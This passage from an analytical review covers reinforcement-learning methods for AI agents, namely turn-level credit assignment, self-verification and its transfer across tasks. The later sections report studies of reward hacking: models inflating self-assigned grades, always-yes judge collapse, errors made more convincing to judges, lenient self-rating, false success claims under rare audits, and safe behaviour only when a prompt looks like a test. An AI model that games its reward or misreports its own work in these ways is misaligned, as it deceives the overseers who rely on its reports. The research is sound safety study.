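In the opening example, no turn could earn the largest boost, because only one run succeeded. If two of the failed runs cited a search and the successful run did not, that search would get an advantage of −0.58 times $w_f$. This penalty starts high, to discourage repeated dead ends, and falls during training to allow more exploration.

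The scheme assumes that turns contribute to the result independently, which is doubtful for self-checks because their value depends on the repair that follows. If two failed runs cite the leap-year test that exposed the fault, and the successful run does not cite a matching test, training with this scheme would discourage the test more than GRPO does. Yin and colleagues tested search agents, and a useful search is more likely than a self-check to help by itself.

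The main benchmark is BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of documents. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3. SUPO, the comparison method in the second row, also trains an agent to summarise its history but gives every turn the same credit.

| Training | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no summaries | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
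| Self-Credit without comparison between runs | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit without the penalty for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Rescaling applied to all turns | 42.2% | 27.7% |
| Rescaling applied to random turns | 38.6% | 32.5% |

The division of credit makes a large difference here, unlike in ReVeal and EvalAct. Self-Credit beats SUPO by about 10 points at 32B and 8.5 at 8B, and it beats ECHO, the strongest other method at 32B, by 5.6 points. These gaps amount to only five to eight questions on the 83-question test set, but they are averages over three training runs.

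The agent's citations were useful only when corrected by comparison with the other runs. Without that comparison, the 8B model did worse than under SUPO's uniform credit. Without the penalty for repeated failures, it searched too much and did not settle on an answer, probably because it was trying to get the boost for cited turns. An agent's judgment of which of its steps mattered is therefore risky to use as the only source of credit, at least for the smaller model.

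Yin and colleagues also compared the citations with the turns that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled important. On a measure that penalizes both missed and needless citations, the trained 32B agent scored 71.7, compared with 60.1 for citing everything and 44.7 for citing at random. This supports the idea that the agent can identify its useful searches, though the stronger model's labels do not measure what caused a success.

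### Training only the decisions

In a research project lasting days, an agent makes its decisions in a few paragraphs, and most of its output carries them out. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, built an agent called MIRA that separates making decisions from carrying them out. An outer model reads selected notes from earlier work and either writes an order for the next investigation or decides to stop. A fresh agent carries out the order and records the results. The outer model orders the verification of a surprising result in the same way, so a self-check can be a whole investigation.

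MIRA-AC, the trained version, applies the policy update only to the outer model's decisions, including the reasoning behind them. In 400 training runs, these decisions and their reasoning made up 25.8% of the logged output from deciding and executing. Everything the executor writes, including tests it runs on its own initiative, gets no direct credit.

Before each decision $t$, the same outer model forecasts how much more the best result will improve by the end of the run. Call this forecast $V_t$, and let $r_t$ be the improvement that the investigation itself brings. Apart from a correction for changes in the model during a run, the advantage is

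$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises affect earlier decisions.

Suppose the forecast is 0.20, and the next investigation rules out a wrong explanation without improving anything, which raises the forecast to 0.35. The agent then wastes its last investigation and the run ends without progress. The values of $\delta$ are +0.15 and −0.35. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the two decisions get advantages of about −0.17 and −0.35, so the informative one gets about half as much blame. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.43, its advantage would be positive. This credit depends on the agent's forecast rising when it rules out an explanation. If the forecast doesn't rise, the decision to test that explanation gets no credit.

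Samanta and colleagues gave the agent only an easily computed proxy for quality during training, then judged its final submissions by a separate evaluation. The table shows tasks solved out of 100 in three settings: finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws, and working out which variables in a network cause others (BNLearn). The last column counts wins over the untrained agent at improving neural networks. The three middle rows use a separate model for the forecasts.

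| Training | Formulas | Physics | BNLearn | Network wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | 76 | – |
| Single-number forecast at every token | 55 | 6 | 63 | 49 |
| Single-number forecast at every decision | 50 | 6 | 84 | 46 |
| Forecast as probabilities, at every decision | 59 | 8 | 76 | 53 |
| MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |

MIRA-AC leads in three settings but does much worse than the untrained agent on BNLearn. Samanta and colleagues conclude that forecasts at each decision work better than forecasts at each token, but they compare the token version with whichever decision version did best in each setting. The two single-number rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in where the forecasts are made. Between these two, forecasting at each decision did better on BNLearn, the same in physics and slightly worse in the other two settings.

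Another MIRA-AC policy, trained on the other three settings together, solved 84 BNLearn tasks. It had been pretrained to make forecasts on BNLearn runs, but had not been trained to make decisions on them. This result makes a general flaw in MIRA-AC a less likely explanation for the fall to 48, and suggests that training on one setting can be unstable. Each row comes from a single training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

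None of these versions also trains the executor, so the results show that training the decisions can help, but not that it works better than training the whole run. A language model compared 400 matched pairs of runs and found that the share containing a test that distinguishes between competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%, while the share repeating minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%.

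### Does it help to locate credit precisely?

Several other papers report gains from finer credit. In *TRACE* (2026), a frozen copy of a language model estimates, after each of a search agent's tool calls, how likely the correct answer is given what the agent has found so far. The change in that estimate becomes the turn's reward. *TRACE* adds this reward to the GRPO advantage for the whole run. Compared with GRPO on the outcome alone, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 34.0% for a 4B model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30B model. The method needs a short answer that the trainer knows in advance, so it would not suit the calendar repair. *CARL* (2025), which concentrates training on critical actions, reports a gain of 2.2 points over GRPO for search agents with up to 32 actions.

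In *HINT-SD* (2026), the model reviews an entire failed run, identifies the turns behind the failure, and writes feedback on them. With that feedback in its prompt, the model then acts as a teacher, showing what the agent could have done instead, and the agent learns to imitate the teacher at those turns only. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and BFCL V3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, *HINT-SD* reports better results than training on the reward alone, imitating the teacher throughout the run, or giving feedback at every turn.

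Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these papers in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. Their main experiment uses the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a customer by looking up records and changing a database. For each repetition, they collected one batch of runs from Qwen3-14B, then trained copies of the model on that batch, dividing credit differently for each copy. The score in the table is the share of required database changes that the agent made correctly on new tasks.

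| Reward and division of credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit only where the database improved | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, that credit moved to random turns | 0.513 |

A reward for partial progress helped only when the credit was spread evenly across all turns. Giving the credit to the turns where progress occurred cancelled the gain, and giving it to random turns was about as bad. On the official measure of task success, the score was 36.7% before training, 40.3% after training with evenly spread credit, and 34.0% when the credit went to the turns where progress occurred.

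The reason is that in 98% of runs, the scoring program could measure progress on only one turn, usually the one that made the final change to the database. But success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, because the agent cannot exchange an order without first finding it. Lookups don't change the database, so a method that credits only visible progress gives them no credit. Most self-checks, such as running a test suite or rereading an order, also leave the work unchanged and get no credit under such a method.

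Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on BFCL V3 with a different model, ToolACE-2-8B. They kept the total credit per run fixed and varied the number of turns that shared it. Success was 4.8 percentage points lower when one turn received all the credit than when all turns shared it equally. The deficit was 1.7 points when about three turns shared the credit, and it disappeared when all tool calls did. This is good evidence that concentrating credit on too few turns does harm, since the result comes from 20 repetitions and the total credit stayed the same.

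The evidence that location makes no difference is weaker. On τ²-bench, the 95% interval for the gap between random and located credit runs from −0.07 to +0.10, so located credit could still have an advantage larger than the 0.053 lost by concentrating credit. With Qwen3-8B on BFCL V3, the gap was 0.002 and the interval was narrower, within ±0.031. In a simulation, locating credit helped once the scoring program could judge about 80% of the necessary steps. The share it can judge is about 15% on τ²-bench and 40% on BFCL V3. Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit with a real model, even when they supplied labels for the useful lookups.

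All their tests with real models also cover only the first update, because after that each copy would collect different runs. Uniform credit is noisy but right on average, so longer training could change the comparison in either direction.

### Do the findings conflict?

The experiments differ most in what happens to the turns that a method does not single out.

| Work | Tasks | Source of credit | Other turns | Comparison |
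|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | Search with short answers | Known answer, judged by a frozen model | Keep the outcome advantage | GRPO on the outcome alone |
| Yin and colleagues | Search | Agent's citations, corrected by other runs | Keep the outcome advantage | Uniform credit, random turns |
| *HINT-SD* | Tool use and apps | Feedback written after a failure | Get no feedback | Feedback or imitation throughout the run |
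| Zhou and colleagues | Retail service and tool use | Visible changes in the task's state | Get no credit | Uniform credit, random turns |

*TRACE* and Self-Credit emphasize some turns but still apply the outcome to all of them, while Zhou and colleagues removed credit from most of the run. Their finding does not contradict a gain from the first approach, and they expect learned signals to help where these restore credit to necessary steps. The comparison in *TRACE* does not show how much of its gain comes from placing credit well, because its frozen model also supplies information about the correct answer that GRPO uses only at the end.

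Self-Credit provides better evidence on whether it matters which turns receive extra credit, because Yin and colleagues also tried rescaling random turns. That gave 38.6% and 32.5% at the two model sizes, close to the 36.9% and 32.1% from SUPO's uniform credit. Rescaling the turns the agent cited scored about 8 points higher than random turns at both sizes. So the choice of turns does seem to matter, as long as the others keep their credit. The comparison is imperfect because Yin and colleagues do not say whether the random sets were the same size as the cited ones.

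*HINT-SD* comes closest to contradicting Zhou and colleagues. It gives feedback on only a few turns and reports gains on BFCL V3, where they found that concentrating credit does harm. But a larger advantage only changes how likely the agent is to repeat what it did, while the teacher in *HINT-SD* shows it what to do instead. A precise correction at a single turn can therefore help even if a reward there does not. *HINT-SD* also reports that feedback is more useful at the relevant turn, which fits this interpretation.

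The title *Coverage, Not Targeting* therefore claims more than the experiments support. They support the narrower rule that a trainer should not remove credit from necessary steps just because the scoring program cannot detect their contribution. For self-checks, a further experiment is needed that keeps the outcome advantage on every turn and compares adding a bonus to tests that exposed a real fault with adding the same bonus to an equal number of random tests. It would have to run well past the first update, so that the agent has time to change how it checks.

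## What happens when the agent's own verdict sets its reward?

In most of the designs so far, known answers or hidden tests determine the reward, and the agent's verdict at most adjusts it. Even EvalAct's self-assigned scores only rescale an advantage that comes from known answers. Many tasks have neither tests nor known answers, so a trainer might use the verdict as the whole reward. After the calendar repair, the agent would grade its patch 8 out of 10 and receive 0.8. But it could give an empty patch 10 out of 10 and receive 1.

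### Why the top grade always pays

Africa and Ting (2026) generalize this observation in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the training program observes. Wireheading means raising the implemented reward by manipulating the measurement. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes.

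The result covers rewards between 0 and 1 and rests on three assumptions. Some manipulating action $a_w$ yields an expected reward of 1, this action is available in every state, and honest task actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Choosing $a_w$ forever earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total possible. A task action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. If $Q(s,a)$ is the best total the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

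$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The manipulating action is therefore better in every state, however much weight the agent gives to the future.

Under self-grading, each action consists of a piece of work $y$ and a grade $g$, and the reward is $g$. The top grade is always available, so an agent whose honest grades average below it can always get more reward by inflating them. A working patch and an empty one get the same reward when both are given the top grade, so the agent has no incentive to prefer either. This doesn't prove that the agent will learn to always give itself the top grade, but GRPO would push it in that direction. A run graded 10 gets a higher advantage than a run graded 7 in the same group, even if the second patch is better. Once every run gets a 10, all advantages are zero and training stops improving the work.

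### Changing only what sets the reward

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. A program scored each answer. For the summaries, it used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions.

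| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The program's score |
| Honest | Yes | The program's score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Because the Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same grading prompt, any difference between them comes from using the grade to set the reward, not from grading itself.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. The true score was about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews under Selfgrade. Under the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

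The Honest condition uses a decoupled reward, meaning that the model's verdict does not set the reward for the work it judges. On summaries, decoupling reduced the gap between the model's grade and the measured score from 0.92 to about 0.55, or by two-fifths. The remaining gap probably overstates the model's overconfidence, because a good summary can score low if it shares few words with the reference. If the Honest summaries scored about 0.20, as in the Control condition, their average grade was about 0.75, which might be fair for a decent summary.

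Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarisation make inflation more attractive. A simpler explanation is that models can't inflate their grades as much on easier tasks. A model that classifies 80% of the reviews correctly cannot inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which is consistent with a reward that doesn't depend on the quality of the work.

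Decoupling removes the incentive to inflate grades but, unlike the Brier score, does not reward accurate ones. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate decoupled grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. They did not test this, and their evidence covers only small models on short tasks.

### Leniency without any training

Models can be lenient towards their own work even when no reward encourages it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same work in different conversational settings. In the baseline, the model rated a patch for a software issue that appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other settings, the patch appeared in the model's own response, and the model rated it in that response or the next one.

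The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 if it gave the rating in a new conversation, 0.92 in the response after the patch, and 0.89 in the same response as the patch. The leniency raised the ratings of failing patches the most. In another test, instructions hidden in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch. In one setting, the bias made the model five times as likely to approve that patch.

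Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, its ratings of insecure code typically stayed within half a point out of 10, regardless of the stated author. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same settings, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so testing a judge only on another model's work can miss the bias.

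If such ratings set the reward, training would start by over-rewarding faulty work. Moving the work to a fresh context largely avoids this bias, and may partly explain why Sion and April's second reader caught more faults. Khullar and colleagues tested simple tasks, so it is unclear how strong the bias is after an agent has spent a hundred turns on an approach.

### Lenient verdicts and convincing errors

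Training can make a model's verdicts even more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one 7-billion-parameter model both wrote and judged responses to instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek R1, had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The reward depended on how many items the first model judged satisfied.

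Dash and colleagues measured real performance with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Without safeguards, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. They call this always-yes collapse because the model comes to answer "yes" to almost every question about its own responses. It can happen because the model uses the same weights to write and judge its responses, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the response or by making the verdict more lenient.

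When the starting model served as a fixed judge instead, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. This supports the paper's explanation, since a fixed judge cannot become more lenient. However, the fixed judge was also too weak to improve the model.

Dash and colleagues add three safeguards. The model judges each item several times, which reduces noise in the reward. It is also trained to judge items, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses when the votes are clear enough to serve as labels. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on some items in responses that failed overall. The table shows scores after 100 training steps.

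| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes per item, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes per item, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Recent responses added to the labelled examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Recent responses added to the labelled examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

None of these versions collapsed, but they trained for only a quarter as long as the run that fell to 55.1%. They also all used labelled examples, which are evidence from outside the model, so the results don't show that votes and penalties alone would keep a self-judging model stable. An outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score much further, to 84.2% after 500 steps.

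A fixed judge can also fail when the model learns to write errors that the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics by having it judge its own answers and learn to prefer the accepted ones. A restricted answer format suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

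Zhou tested whether the answers had changed by having the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the errors had become more convincing. In a control run with the same data and algorithm, rewarding answers that matched the correct one caused no such inflation and raised accuracy by about 3 points. A panel of three models from different developers offered limited protection. Even when all three had to agree, they accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and 55% of those from after.

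The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. When the model could reason step by step and got 76% to 88% of the answers right, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The same limit may explain the low inflation on film reviews.

Zhou cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1% by making it commit to its own answer before using the one it had to judge. The method still worked when the verdict became the training reward. But the test favored this method, because the model could solve about 93% of the problems as a judge and only 20% in the restricted format. An agent that already uses its full ability on the task would not have that advantage when judging. The method also requires the judge to compare final answers, which would fail on the calendar repair for the same reason as MAKER's voting.

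### When does a checklist beat a single judgement?

When a judge scores a response against a checklist, random errors in the separate judgements partly cancel, but a failed response can still earn partial credit. Dash and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B as a judge both with a checklist and with a single verdict per response. With a single verdict, it accepted only 48% of correct responses and rejected 66% of faulty ones. With a checklist, it recognised 87% of the satisfied requirements and 72% of the violated ones.

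Using these rates, suppose a checklist has six items and the judge's errors on them are independent. For a response that meets all six requirements and should get a reward of 1, the average squared error of the reward is 0.52 with a single verdict and 0.03 with the checklist. For a response that meets only five, and should get 0 if the aim is full compliance, the error is 0.34 with a single verdict and 0.62 with the checklist. The checklist is much better at recognising good work, but it gives too much reward to near misses. Soft-SVeRL includes a setting that scales down partial credit.

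When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge in training, the IFEval score was 84.2% with checklists and 80.8% with single verdicts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it was 85.0% with checklists and 85.6% with single verdicts. Dash and colleagues conclude that checklists help most when single judgements are noisy.

Checklist quality also matters. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training with checklists from the starting model gave 75.1%, while training with checklists from DeepSeek R1 gave 82.4%. An agent that wrote its own checklist could leave out the same requirements it forgot in its work.

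### Rare audits

A trainer with a few known answers could let the agent grade itself and audit only some of its claims. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, this fails if audits are too rare. In one of four environments with deliberate loopholes, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. With infrequent audits, they learned to claim success regardless of the truth. They first did so by chance, and training reinforced the claims that earned reward.

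A simple calculation shows how often audits would have to happen. Suppose that a claim of success earns 1, an admission of failure earns 0, and a false claim that an audit exposes costs a penalty $P$. If audits cover a share $a$ of the claims, a false claim earns $(1-a) - aP$ on average. Honesty pays better only if

$$a > \frac{1}{1+P}$$

If 5% of claims were audited, the penalty would have to exceed 19. These payoffs are illustrative and differ from those in IBM's experiment.

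Of the other three environments, one rewarded safe behaviour only when a prompt looked like a test, one rewarded summaries with high word overlap, and one let the model edit the score field in its code submissions. IBM Research reports that, across all four environments, learning one exploit generally helped models use or discover others. Student models trained on the outputs of a model that cheated also cheated more. The report gives no effect sizes and does not isolate self-grading, so it is only weak evidence that inflated self-grades in particular lead to other kinds of cheating.

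### A self-generated reward that helped

Some agents have nevertheless improved when their own verdicts contributed to the reward. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Guide. Before each action, the agent reviews the run so far, labels the latest turn positive, neutral or negative, and gives a short reason. The label and reason then go into the prompt for the next action.

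During part of training, the labels also count as rewards $r_t$ of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total reward for a run is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the outcome reward from the environment and $\lambda$ sets how far the trainer trusts the labels. For the first 40 training steps, $\lambda$ is 0, so the labels guide actions but earn nothing. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls back to 0 by step 80. Training ends at step 100. The delay gives the labels time to become useful, and the final phase brings the agent back to the real goal.

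The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld's household tasks, ScienceWorld's simulated experiments and WebShop's online purchases. Each cell lists the results for ordinary GRPO, GRPO with guidance only, and the full method, in that order.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 → 81.3 → 89.8 | 42.6 → 49.3 → 52.1 | 32.0 → 49.2 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 → 91.4 → 96.9 | 59.3 → 62.6 → 65.0 | 71.9 → 77.3 → 78.1 |
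| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 → 92.2 → 95.3 | 64.0 → 72.5 → 75.4 | 65.6 → 76.6 → 80.5 |

The full method does best in all nine cases. On average, using the self-check to guide the choice of actions adds 8.2 percentage points, about two-thirds of the total gain, and the reward for labels adds the other 4.1. Most of the gains in ReVeal and EvalAct also came from adding a check.

The formula does not prevent an agent from inflating its own grades. An ALFWorld run can last 50 turns, so at full trust an agent could collect 5 points by praising every turn, while success typically earns 1. A long failed run full of praise could earn more than a short successful one. GRPO also trains the labels along with the actions, so it could reinforce the praise directly.

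Several features may explain why performance did not collapse. The outcome reward stayed in place throughout, unlike in the Selfgrade condition. It was also the only reward during the first 40 steps, so the agent benefited from labels that helped it act well. A false "positive" could lead to a bad next action and make the agent lose the outcome reward. The rating prompt also presents the run as material to assess, which resembles the fresh context in which Khullar and colleagues found less leniency.

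Wang and colleagues tested the schedule with Qwen3-1.7B. The success rates match its WebShop results.

| Use of the labels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guidance only | 49.2% |
| Full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Delayed reward, no reduction at the end | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than never rewarding them, which supports the delay. The low score could come from inflated labels or from labels that were inaccurate early on. The reduction at the end matters less, because the agent still did better without it than with guidance only. Keeping the period of trust short therefore cannot be the main reason training remained stable.

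Wang and colleagues do not report whether positive labels became more common, which would directly test for inflation. They provide indirect evidence from WebShop, where they kept the acting model fixed and varied only the source of its guidance. Success was 18% with guidance from training step 10, 25% from step 40, and 27% from step 80. If the labels had become uniformly positive, the later guidance should have been less useful, although the written reasons could still have helped.

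Another way to limit inflation is to let the agent's verdict lower its reward but never raise it. In *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a strategy at the start of a run and identifies which of its actions neither follow the strategy nor advance the task. Those actions receive a penalty alongside the outcome reward. An agent that never criticised itself would avoid the penalties but still have to complete the task to earn anything. With a 7-billion-parameter model, StraTA reached 93.1% on ALFWorld and 84.2% on WebShop. Those results also depend on the strategies and on how StraTA samples and rewards them, so they do not isolate the value of the self-judgement.

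## Does learning to check carry over to solving and to other tasks?

Wang and colleagues tested Self-Guide on the kinds of task the agents had trained on. Developers can't foresee every task an agent will meet, so a trained self-check is more useful if it transfers, meaning that it also helps with skills or tasks that the training left out.

Learning to check might carry over in three ways. An agent that learns to judge calendar repairs might become better at making them, one that learns to check mathematics might also check software better, and one that learns to check its work in short runs might still do so usefully after two hundred turns. The evidence is strongest for transfer from checking to solving, and most of it comes from mathematics.

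### Between checking and solving

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded one copy of a model for solving mathematics problems and another copy only for judging whether its own answers were right. They used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained each copy with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same set of problems.

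Training data for checking comes from the current model, which answers each problem in a batch eight times. A program labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The trainer drops malformed answers and any problem that the model got wrong every time. From the rest, it selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread across many different problems, so that the model gains nothing by always giving the same verdict. The model then judges each selected answer and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

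Chen and colleagues also tried two schedules that combine checking and solving. Verify-Init is 400 steps of checking followed by 600 steps of solving. Verify-Alter alternates between the two, and each checking phase uses answers from the solving phase before it. For comparison, an existing method mixes both rewards in every step. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

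| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verify-Init | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Verify-Alter | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only on checking solved about as many problems on average as models trained on solving, but the results varied by benchmark. At 7B, the model trained on checking scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, a general set of problems, and 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME competition. Verify-Alter beat training on solving alone at every size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The 600 steps of solving in Verify-Init added almost nothing to the results of checking alone. The figures don't include a measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Checking also takes extra computation because the model has to write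 answers before it can judge them.

Matching solving-only training is less impressive if that training achieved little. The main results leave out the untrained models, but a separate test on four benchmarks includes the untrained 1.5B model, with each answer decided by majority vote. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the model trained on solving 23.4%, and the model trained on checking 25.1%. Checking did help, then, but solving had set a low bar. (Voting can hide some gains, because it already corrects many occasional mistakes.)

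Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on checking detects errors in its own solution sooner. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue from there. The model trained on checking recovered much more often than the others, while training on solving barely helped. The result is encouraging for long tasks, where an agent has to continue from a history that includes its own errors.

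Another, simpler explanation for the gain in solving is that training on checking may be partly training on solving. Chen and colleagues describe the model as judging an answer without seeing the reasoning that produced it, and the surest way to do that for a mathematics problem is to solve the problem again. If this explains the gain, it may not extend to checks such as running a test suite, which an agent can do without knowing how to fix the bug.

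The models trained on checking also wrote shorter solutions than those trained on solving. The solutions were 24% shorter for the smallest model, 41% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fewer pointless rechecks. Part of the difference may be because training on solving makes answers longer.

Transfer from solving to checking was less reliable. The next table shows how often the models correctly judged solutions written by another model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

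| Model | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching gain in checking. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model gained nearly as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the difference disappears in larger models.

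Evidence from agents is also mixed. *R3L* (2026), a method in which agents reflect on an attempt and retry it, trains directly on corrections that worked. It reports that reflection skills declined under two other methods that lack this training. But Xue and colleagues found that StraTA agents became better at judging their own steps. Their judgements agreed with GPT-5.5's in 72.6% of cases before training and 90.1% after 50 training steps. Part of this rise could be because the agents made fewer bad steps, which made their steps easier to judge.

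### Checking when progress stalls

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination at a much larger scale, in a 560-billion-parameter agent model. When the model's progress on solving stalls or it seems stuck in a poor strategy, training switches to a self-verification phase in which the model judges its own runs. To discourage the model from collecting easy rewards for checking, training puts more weight on difficult cases and ties the influence of each verdict to the quality of the run.

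Meituan states that the phase speeds up training and improves solving, but gives no figures for its effect. The ablation in its account of the training compares agents trained with and without noisy instructions and unreliable tools, and does not isolate self-verification. Three members of Chen's team also work at Meituan, so Meituan's claim isn't independent support for the team's results.

*V1* (2026) trains a model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them, scoring each program from 1 to 10. The model's first attempts were correct more often than after reinforcement learning on writing alone, even when it made no comparisons at test time. This is some evidence that learning to check helps in programming as well as mathematics, though the programming tasks also require only a single answer.

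### From one domain to another

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests how training in one domain affects checking in others. It trains five copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on a different domain: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, and agentic tool use. Each copy then judges its own answers on four benchmarks, one for each domain except tool use. It sees only the final answer in outcome checks and the full reasoning in process checks. The table shows average scores for correct judgement.

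| Model | Outcome check | Process check |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Agent tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| The five copies merged into one model | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| One model trained on all five domains | 73.9 | 58.1 |

All five copies improved at outcome checks, but only the agent copy clearly improved at process checks. It had the highest process score on all four benchmarks, even though none of the benchmarks involved tools. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to agent training, in which a model has to keep interpreting what its tools return. That is plausible, but the study did not vary the amount of tool feedback while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

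Process checking declines partly because training does not transfer between domains. Training on mathematics raised the process score on mathematics from 91.8 to 93.8 but lowered it on science questions from 73.4 to 56.2. Training on coding lowered the score on mathematics from 91.8 to 82.9.

The study also reports that models with higher solving accuracy tended to be better at outcome checks (a correlation of 0.63) and worse at process checks (−0.53). The negative correlation depends heavily on the agent copy and the model trained on all five domains. Without those two, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.2, which is weak evidence that better solving in general makes process checks worse.

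Whether the model judges its answers better with its reasoning in view depends on the task. Before reinforcement learning, seeing the reasoning helped it judge mathematics (91.8 with the reasoning, 72.9 without) and code (95.7 with, 84.4 without), but made it worse at judging whether it had followed instructions (72.3 with, 81.6 without). According to the study, the reasoning states what the model intends, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the model gives credit for that intention without noticing that the answer has four.

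This explanation can't account for the worst result. The model trained on all five domains followed instructions correctly in 93.5% of cases, so it had few failures to wrongly accept. Yet its process score on instructions was only 27.5. If that score is ordinary accuracy, the model must have rejected many correct answers or given unusable verdicts. An agent that relied on this check would keep trying to fix work that was already correct.

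The same model solved about as many problems as the merged one, so its solving scores did not show that its process checks had collapsed. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the collapse to interference between domains. But this model trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for each separate copy, so longer training could also be the cause.

### Checking retrieved evidence

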